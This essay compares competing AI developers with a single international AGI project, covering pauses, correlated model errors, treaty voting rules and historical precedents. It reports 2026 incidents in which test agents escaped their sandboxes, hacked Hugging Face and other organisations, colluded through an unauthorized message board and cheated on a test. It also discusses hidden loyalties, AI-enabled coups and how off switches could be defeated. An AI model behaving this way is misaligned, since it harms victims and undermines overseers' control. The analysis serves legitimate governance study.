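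Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company can stop without a particular accident forcing it to. The company announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, when new shareholders had strong reason to want the next model soon. Accidents at several companies had made caution more respectable that year, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would have done in a year without them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

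All the pauses were partial, and the companies chose when they began and ended. A security pause is easier to end than most. Engineers can list the flaws, repair them and check whether an agent can still escape, and then the company can resume. If the problem were that a model seemed to be hiding its aims, nobody would know how long a repair might take or how to confirm it had worked. None of the 2026 training pauses has yet shown whether a company would wait under those conditions.

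A company's lead suggests how long it could wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival keeps going, a complete 11-day stop would use up about 12 percent of the lead, and a six-week stop would use up nearly half. A three-month stop would bring the companies level, and a six-month stop would leave the cautious company three months behind. A partial pause uses up less of the lead because some research continues, which is one reason companies prefer it.

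The pauses people think they might need in an emergency are longer than that. MacAskill wanted to be able to stop for a few months at a time, and Buterin for a year or two. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Whether it could keep that promise would depend on its directors and shareholders agreeing with him when stopping would cost them the most.

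Competing developers can stop part of their work for weeks, and sometimes do so before an accident forces them to, which weakens the claim that they cannot stop at all. But this record does not weaken the more important claim that they could not stop for long while their rivals continued, and so far no company has tried to.

### Whether one Western project would race China harder

Merging the Western companies would remove the Western rivals a few months behind the leader, but not the Chinese ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With the same lead, a single Western project could stop for perhaps six months or a year before Chinese developers caught up, rather than the three months a company might have today. This gain would shrink if, as Hadshar and Davidson warned, China merged its own developers in response or Washington found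 it politically harder to pause.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how a fiercer rivalry with China could cancel the gain from having fewer teams. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and two teams with an enmity of 1 both give 2, so with µ at 1 the chance of disaster is 50 percent either way. American companies share employees, suppliers and courts, and may not mind much if another one wins. Two governments that each regard the other's victory as a catastrophe might race harder than four companies that don't.

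Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that starts racing gives its opponent a reason to fear domination and may convince it that a mutual pause is impossible. They did not think the United States and China were racing to AGI in 2025, because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor evidence about investment showed China pursuing such a race. If that was right, an American project to beat China might have caused China to start racing. But their evidence is more than a year old, and it concerned governments. Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first",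 so rivalry with China still influences companies' decisions when development is distributed among them.

One large project might also be a more tempting target. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. The threat of sabotage could slow both sides for a time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that it could also start a war, for example if a government fired missiles at a data center it wrongly believed was training a dangerous model. They can't tell whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. As developers learn to do more with less computation, destroying a few large data centers would also delay a rival less.

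The same concentration could make an agreement easier. Each government would have one counterpart to watch and bargain with, and neither would have to persuade several companies to stop. Two parties can also build the mutual confidence described in the copying example more easily than many companies can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor agreements with inspection and penalties for cheating. But regulators could also stop several Western companies, so a treaty with China would not require a merger. Without such a treaty, one Western project could pause for longer than the companies can, but probably not for several years.

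## Whether more developers find more mistakes

Competition does the most harm when a developer has to stop work. Its supporters expect it to help most with finding mistakes, because engineers at rival companies may notice faults that a single project's staff would overlook, but this works only if the rivals don't all overlook the same faults.

### When an extra checker helps

Suppose five checkers examine a new model, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent, so together they find it 97 percent of the time. Now suppose that none of them can detect 30 percent of flaws, perhaps because they all use the same tests, and that each checker finds half of the rest. Together they find 97 percent of the remaining 70 percent, which is 68 percent of all flaws.

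| Checkers | Flaws found if every flaw is visible | Flaws found if 30 percent are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 97% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69.9% |

Adding more checkers like these five would never raise the last column above 70 percent, and a sixth would add about one percentage point. A sixth checker who could find half of the hidden flaws would add 15 points, even if she found nothing else.

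Rival developers have some reasons to differ, since they choose their own methods and their employees don't depend on a rival's managers for promotion. But they train on much of the same internet text and pay some of the same contractors to test their models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate safety teams inside a single project. These teams would answer to the same leaders, but they could examine a model from its first day of training, whereas a rival can usually test only models that have been released.

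### How alike today's models are

Researchers have measured the overlap between AI models' errors more often than the overlap between their developers' errors. The two are connected because models reflect their developers' data and methods, and because companies increasingly use AI to check AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With four choices, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten choices, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer,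 with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed.

Models from the same company agreed on their errors only modestly more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, holding accuracy and some other features constant. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. If that pattern holds at the frontier, the companies with the best models are the least able to use them to catch each other's errors. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

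When models give the same wrong answer, the cause may be a tricky question more than any similarity between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers compare. This is quite relevant to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no information.

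Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, on ten benchmarks. They accounted for tricky questions by using the answers of all the other models as the baseline for each pair. They also measured how similarly the models write by compressing their answers to open-ended questions in pairs, since a compression program saves more space on two texts together when the second repeats patterns from the first. They adjusted this measure for the mix of characters each model used. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 means as many as possible, the pairs that wrote most alike scored about 0.17 and the pairs that wrote least alike scored roughly half that, about 0.09. But even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance, and Tieman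 and Markou warn that coming from a different company doesn't make a model's failures independent. Their evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that choosing dissimilar models would make a system safer.

### Rivals compared with teams in one project

Experiments with AI-written software come closest to comparing rivals with teams inside one project. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then let groups of five programs vote on each answer. When one model had written all five, voting achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44 percent when the group mixed models. The mixed groups roughly correspond to rivals, and the single-model groups to teams that all rely on one project's model.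 A project could narrow the gap by paying to train several different models.

The programs failed together even more often on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is a bad sign for safety because the worst accidents are likely to happen under unusual conditions. No combination of models beat the strongest model working alone.

Programs written separately can share mistakes, whether people or AI wrote them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defense program without talking to each other, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with 48 AI-written programs and a million inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, against about 115 expected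 if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs written with the same company's tool and 55 percent of pairs written with different tools.

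Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two sound ones could outvote it. By analogy, having several developers probably protects people better against one company's unusual mistake than against a mistake the whole industry makes.

These voting results understate the value of extra checkers, because a vote comes out right only if a majority is right, while a single person can find a flaw. If four companies miss a danger and the fifth finds it, the fifth can warn everybody. The warning helps only if somebody believes it, though, and a company that calls its competitors' models dangerous will be suspected of wanting to slow them down. Competition may therefore help people notice a mistake while making it harder to get anyone to admit it.

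### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did and announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert on July 19, according to a technical report it published in August. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

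OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around May 26 an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server, and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later. The incident response leaders didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), described this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. More people looking for problems would have done little good unless someone who could stop the tests had listened to them.

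OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April. The first two organizations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. In four of the runs, the model eventually identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning, and the attack continued. Evidence of the mistake was therefore in Anthropic's records for weeks or months before anyone looked for it.

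The contractor Irregular had run those tests. Both companies had wrongly believed that the test machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then informed the other affected developers in late July and regards the breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as a single issue. This fault was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

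Meta learned of its breach from Irregular and disclosed it on August 5 (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Irregular called it exactly the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google's case became public only in September, when Bloomberg reported it and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

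| Breach | Who noticed | How long it took | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents with Hugging Face's help | OpenAI found its own role a week after the attack ended | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI on July 21 |
| Anthropic models at three organizations, from April | Anthropic, in its own records | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic on July 30 |
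| Meta model at one company, May | Irregular, which told Meta | About two months | Meta on August 5 |
| Google model at three companies, May | Irregular, which told Google | About two months | Bloomberg, with Google's confirmation, on September 18 |

No company credited a competitor with discovering its breach. A victim noticed the first attack, a developer found its own breaches by reading its records, and a contractor told the other companies about theirs. Journalists made Google's case public about seven weeks after Google learned of it.

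Rivalry still played an indirect part. OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to look, and Irregular learned of the fault as a result. With a single project, both discoveries would have depended on its managers deciding to search the records of their other teams. Hugging Face, which competes very little with the frontier developers, would still have noticed an attack from any of them.

Competition may also have encouraged Anthropic to publish quickly. Its post commends OpenAI's openness but also lists ways in which Anthropic's own incidents were less serious, including that the company found them through a proactive review and that its models had used an open path to the internet instead of a newly discovered flaw. A company comparing itself with a rival is biased, but the comparison gave readers details that a developer without a rival might have left out.

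### One contractor for four companies

From May until late July, four of the world's leading AI developers and a specialist security company all failed to notice that the tests were reaching real systems. If each of the five had independently had an even chance of noticing, the probability of all five missing it would have been about 3 percent. But their chances were probably not independent. Anthropic and Irregular both falsely believed that the machines were offline, which made them unlikely to look for internet activity, and OpenAI blamed a similar misunderstanding with Irregular.

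The shared contractor also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One badly configured test environment was behind all four incidents, but because they came out one by one, they seemed to show that four companies had separately lost control of four models. Constantin argues that the fault is better evidence of how companies manage suppliers than of loss of control.

Sharing a contractor makes it more likely that all the companies fail together, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each contractor has a 10 percent chance of setting up its tests badly. Four companies would average 0.4 failures among them whether they used separate contractors or the same one. But the chance that all four fail is 0.01 percent with separate contractors and 10 percent with a shared one. An advantage of sharing is that when one customer finds the fault, the contractor can warn the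 others, as Irregular did within days of hearing from Anthropic.

On August 7 Irregular, the firm behind the AI hacking incidents, refused to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had already informed Google. Contractors have a reason to keep their customers' secrets, so outside testers who work for the developers may notice a mistake without being free to announce it.

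### When rivals examined each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors. Each company learned something from tests it hadn't designed, which is the mechanism that supporters of competition describe, but the testing required both companies' permission. Weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

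Companies are also selective about what they let outside investigators see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited the nonprofit evaluator METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to study its agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found, in Greenblatt's (2026) summary, that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used the unauthorized message board, and that within four hours the agents had devised a way to cheat on the test. They were explaining an incident that OpenAI already knew about. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had also asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Those dates excluded the warnings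 of May and June, which are publicly known because OpenAI described them itself. Under the LessWrong edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a reader objected to the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access to evidence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' investigations. An evaluator that sees several companies' records can recognize a pattern in incidents that each company would take for isolated accidents. But if every company came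 to rely on METR, the whole industry would miss whatever METR missed, much as happened with Irregular.

Public institutes can also check developers' models. Maundrill reports that an OpenAI update of August 4 credited Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with identifying two further incidents. In September 2025, OpenAI described how the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The Center's staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those protections about half the time. The Center doesn't compete with OpenAI, but its staff had skills that OpenAI's reviewers lacked, like the sixth checker who can see some of the hidden flaws.

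A government could send the same experts into a single project. They could test only what the project gave them, but experts testing companies' models face the same limit, and governments can restrict access too. Customers and rivals have even less access. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. No competitor could have bought access to it, and the joint tests of 2025 covered only released models. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the most dangerous models may spend longer inside the companies before anyone else can try them. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover such models, whereas competition for customers gives outsiders access to a model only when the company decides to sell it.

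## Whether a single project could itself be corrected

A government can monitor a company that worries it, threaten the company, and take it over as a last resort. Forethought therefore thinks a private developer is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, and points out that these constraints don't bind a project the government runs itself. Supporters of a single project need other checks, and they propose votes for allied countries, off switches, split weights and an expiry date. All of these would have to work against people who control the most capable AI in existence.

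### How a small group could use AI to seize power

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who obey and civil servants who keep collecting taxes. Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991 but gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance.

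In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting a leader replace people who might refuse with AI systems that obey him. A general with 10,000 military robots may need only the authority to instruct them, whereas he would have to win over the officers of 10,000 human soldiers.

A leader could also use hidden loyalties, which a developer might train into a model that passes every test. If that model helped build its successors, it could train the same loyalty into them, and ministries and armies might adopt them without knowing about it. Or a few people might keep the best models for themselves and use them as the equivalent of a huge expert staff working on cyberattacks, weapons and propaganda. Nobody outside the group would have comparable AI to detect or resist the plan.

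A single project gives its leaders exclusive access to frontier AI from the start, unless some rule makes them share it. Having only one project also makes hidden loyalties in its models harder to find. Auditors would probably need AI to examine a very complex model, and the best AI available to them would come from the project they were auditing. They could keep an older model from before the period under suspicion or train a small one, but either would be weaker than the model they had to examine.

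Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures that a single project could adopt, such as training models to refuse to help anyone seize power, auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have specialized internal auditors and a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at every development checkpoint. She also wants a response plan for an internal power grab, which she assigns to a geopolitics division whose other work is tracking adversaries' AI and preparing for diplomacy. That might work against a rogue engineer, but if the director were seizing power, the division would need to report to someone the director could not dismiss.

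### What 52 percent of the votes would decide

In MacAskill's plan, other governments are the main check on the United States. But on ordinary decisions, the other countries would lose 52 to 48 even if they all voted together. The draft lists the major decisions, and all others are ordinary. The list does not include the budget, the choice of director, the size of a training run or who may test a model before its release.

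MacAskill also argues that a coalition is less likely than one country to become authoritarian because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine founders' leaders has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to abuse the project. If each founder had one vote, at least five leaders would have to want this, which has about a 0.09 percent chance. If one country holds 52 percent of the votes, its leader alone can make any ordinary decision, and the chance returns to 10 percent. Real leaders influence each other, so 0.09 percent is too low, but a coalition still loses most of its protection when one member has a majority.

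Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States would need another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points in total, which is just enough if all of them agree. But the United States could also get those points from countries that bought shares later, without the support of any founding ally. Forethought's summary of the proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of them could block a major decision. The treaty text leaves that requirement out.

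The United States could also block any major decision by itself. This matters especially for amending and enforcing the treaty. The other members could never reduce American power without American consent, and if the United States broke its promises, for example by secretly training a model for its own military, they would need its vote to punish it. They could still act outside the project, perhaps by refusing to sell the United States chipmaking equipment, but the treaty would not help them.

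The two-thirds rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose members approve a set of limits on the AI's instructions and discover a year later that a loophole lets models withhold information from some member governments. Closing the loophole would again take two-thirds of the votes, and a member that benefits from it may have enough votes to block the change. A better rule might require a large majority to deploy a model or loosen a limit but let a small minority stop a model or tighten a limit, though a minority could abuse that power to obstruct.

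The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of those that carry votes. Companies may buy shares but get no votes from them. Ten percent of the shares belong to countries in good standing, which may have no votes unless they join, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only voting shares count, the American position varies a great deal.

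| Who has votes | Total voting points | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with all shares sold to countries | 100 | 52% | No |
| Members only, with all shares sold to countries | 90 | 58% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing, before any shares are sold | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | Yes |

On this reading, the United States could pass amendments alone on the first day, before any outside country had bought a share. It could keep that power if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, or at least 12 if countries in good standing had no votes. Lawyers could fix this by counting every share, sold or not, and by restoring the founders' requirement. An error in a first draft is weak evidence against the idea. But he chose the 52 percent on purpose, because he doubts that the United States would join with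 less.

### Off switches and split weights

MacAskill's off switches are the only safeguard in his plan that an ally could use without asking for American votes. New Zealand, with perhaps 2 percent of the votes, could stop work that the United States wanted to continue. That would encourage small countries to speak up in meetings and larger ones to listen. But the draft treaty does not mention the switches, or the division of the weights among the founders. If members installed the switches by an ordinary vote, the United States could remove them the same way. The switches would have to be in the treaty, with a rule against removing them without their holders' consent.

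Suppose the treaty did give each of the nine founders a switch. A leader who used one would stop the AI for everyone, including people in his own country. That might do little harm in the project's first year. Once hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the models, a prime minister would need very strong evidence before turning them off, and evidence of a planned seizure of power is likely to be ambiguous. A founder might also halt the AI by mistake or for leverage. If each had a 5 percent chance of misusing its switch in a given year, independently of the others, the project would suffer at least one needless halt in about 37 percent of years. After two or three of those, members might well agree to remove the switches.

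Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder can destroy only its own share of the chips, would be easier for the United States to accept. Forethought grants that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the stronger version. But if the allies destroyed their half of the project's chips, the United States would keep the other half. If better algorithms tripled what the project got from the same computation each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, it would recover its lost capacity in less than eight months.

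The strong version has a harder problem, because half the data centers would be on American soil, behind American guards, where engineers could study and rewire the switches. The project's AI would also be very good at finding flaws in software, including the software that controls the switches. Forethought speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to disarm other military powers without bloodshed. A project that could do that could also protect its own power supply. The switches would therefore be most reliable early in an intelligence explosion, when allies had the least evidence that they should use them, and would fail later, when the evidence was plain. This is the dilemma Collingridge described for young technologies, but it would unfold over months instead of decades.

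Buterin's weekly signatures suggest a sturdier design. If chips stop unless they receive a fresh authorization, a government that wants to escape the check has to get around the chips' restriction, whereas with an ordinary switch it only has to block a signal. Engineers could still manage this, perhaps by making new chips without the restriction, but that would take time in which other countries could respond.

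Splitting the weights among the founders protects a stored copy. Under MacAskill's rule, the United States would need five other founders to decrypt it, so if an ally had shut the data centers down, the United States could not restart the model elsewhere on its own. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controls the machines in an American data center might be able to copy them, however carefully the founders guard their parts of the key. Special chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which would make copying much harder. The founders would then have to trust the companies that design the chips, and the leading designers are American.

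The allies' other source of leverage is the supply of chips. The United States depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, and Forethought thinks this puts US allies in a better position than they had when the United States led the world in satellites. Forethought adds that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. This safeguard, like the others, therefore weakens as the project succeeds.

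### What happened to Intelsat's expiry date

MacAskill's draft sets an expiry date of five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest, which would make everyone renegotiate. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Appointing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could choose its members, though it could not move the 2045 deadline. The draft does not specify what would happen if the deadline passed without a new agreement.

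Intelsat, the satellite organization on which he modeled the project, shows how a project's manager may also lead the body that oversees it. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, recounts that the US government first thought its new satellite company, Comsat, might negotiate separate agreements with individual countries. European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization. In August 1964 they accepted interim rules under which the United States had about 60 percent of the votes and Comsat managed the system. Comsat was also the largest owner, and one of its vice presidents, who had drafted the law that created the company, chaired the committee that made Intelsat's top decisions. Pelton, who worked for him, doesn't suggest that he abused the position, but members who thought Comsat was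 managing the system badly had to complain to a committee led by one of its executives.

The rules gave the other members more protection than MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI does. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) listed fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and the manager's pay, that needed votes exceeding the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. For some of these, the margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days, so that the Europeans could not block them forever. The committee could not meet unless the members attending held 8.5 points more of the vote than the United States. Any country could leave with three months' notice, whereas MacAskill's draft has no clause on leaving. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously,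 which suggests that a dominant member that still needs its partners may treat them better than its share of the vote would imply.

The 1964 treaty set a target of January 1, 1970 for permanent arrangements but kept the interim rules in force until something replaced them. The negotiating conference opened in February 1969 and did not settle a text until May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) entered into force on February 12, 1973, more than three years late, and the United States kept its majority throughout the delay. The new agreement capped the American share at 40 percent and took management away from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979.

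Intelsat is the best evidence that a dominant country will keep a promise to give up control. Supporters of a single project can fairly say that the interim American majority ended without a crisis, on roughly the terms everyone had expected. But in 1964 everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought writes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance grows over time, which an intelligence explosion would make likely. The Europeans could also hope to build their own satellites. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with regional systems, and in the 1990s with fiber-optic cables, which forced it to lower its prices. A project with a monopoly on AGI would have no such competitors, because members and countries in good standing would have promised not to train rivals to it.

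A treaty could penalize the strongest member for delay. If the United States lost five percentage points of its vote for every year without a permanent agreement, its share would fall from 52 to 47 percent after the first year, and it would lose its majority. That would give it a reason to finish the negotiations, provided it had to respect votes it lost.

### The atomic bomb and Soviet biology

In 1946 the United States proposed something closer to a single project for the whole world. The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on June 14, would have created an international authority to own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only in stages, after the authority was working. Baruch insisted that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet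 Union wanted the United States to ban and destroy the weapons first, and expected the authority to have a majority friendly to the United States. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

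The Baruch Plan can't show whether such an authority could correct its mistakes, because the authority was never created. The episode does show that governments care who would control enforcement. MacAskill's draft would give the United States a veto over punishment, which Baruch refused to allow the Soviet Union, and countries outside the founding group, especially China, would notice this. A government may also refuse to join a project that could later act against it, even if the people who wrote the safeguards think they are good.

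The United States did correct its own atomic project. The Army had run the bomb program during the war, and a 1945 bill would have left military officers with a large role afterward. Scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against the bill, and Congress passed a different law, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. At the start of 1947, less than 18 months after the war ended, a commission of five civilians took over a secret government monopoly that had just produced the most powerful weapon in history. The generals did not fight the transfer. This is probably the best precedent for a national AI project.

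The Atomic Energy Commission, the new monopoly, corrected itself slowly. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until a 1974 law separated the two jobs. The Commission told people living near the Nevada test site, where tests began in 1951, that the fallout was not dangerous, and Congress didn't agree to compensate them until 1990. In 1954 the Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and had later advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government canceled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Congress could change who was in charge by passing a law, but insiders who disagreed had little protection, and secrecy kept the public from noticing the Commission's errors.

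The generals who gave up the bomb could not have used it to win a dispute with Congress, because a nuclear weapon is useless for persuading voters, monitoring senators or replacing officials who refuse orders. AI might be useful for all three, so a president or director with a monopoly on AGI would have a better means of resisting Congress than any officer had in 1946.

Soviet biology shows what happens when an authority can punish people for being right. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected modern genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired during their lives. He became head of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. Police arrested one of his critics, the country's leading plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced at a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee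 had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Khrushchev, who also protected him, fell from power in October 1964.

Biologists in other countries knew that Lysenko was wrong, and their work on DNA continued through the 1950s. Competition abroad helped people notice the mistake but didn't make the Soviet authorities admit it for 16 years. If one authority had controlled biology everywhere, the evidence against him would have been much thinner. Soviet ideologues planned a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics in 1949, but the government canceled it, reportedly because the scientists building the atomic bomb said they needed both theories. In the late 1950s Igor Kurchatov, who had led the bomb project, gave geneticists a refuge in his institute.

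The rulers of a single project would want its AI to work, as Stalin wanted his bomb to work, so they would probably listen to an engineer who told them it was failing. They would have less reason to listen to someone who said they were using it wrongly. Lysenko's power depended on a police state, and critics in a democracy risk their careers, not their lives. But that risk is enough to keep many people quiet, especially if the project is the only employer in their field.

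### Governments as correctors and obstacles in 2026

For part of 2026, until October, the US government blocked developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models. The institute had helped OpenAI identify two incidents that summer, so the block kept a capable checker away from the models for which early warnings matter most. The government may have had reasons to worry about sharing sensitive technology, and its reversal within the year is some evidence that ordinary politics can correct such decisions. But Britain had no formal means of challenging the block while it lasted.

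Under MacAskill's treaty, Britain would have a vote, but probably only about 2% of the total. Early testing by members' institutes is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could impose the same block by an ordinary vote. Britain's off switch would be a much stronger bargaining tool, but a rather extreme one for a dispute about testing. A simpler remedy would be for the treaty to give every founder's institute the right to test every model before the project deploys it.

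In the suspension of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, a government stopped a company. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline itself, but it did so to comply with export controls, so the order effectively came from Washington. If the government was right about the danger, it had found a way to act quickly without new legislation. If it was wrong, customers lost two useful models for a few weeks. We can't tell from the episode whether the government was right, and a company under such an order has little power to force officials to publish their evidence.

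The order at least passed between two organizations with different interests. Anthropic had a commercial reason to look for mistakes in the government's case, and the government had no sales to lose by stopping the models. In a national project, the official who found a model dangerous and the director who wanted to keep it running would both work for the president, who could settle the matter privately as he chose. A court or a committee of Congress might provide an independent check, but only if the law gave it access to secret work and the staff to understand it.

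### Whether a few private companies would be easier to correct

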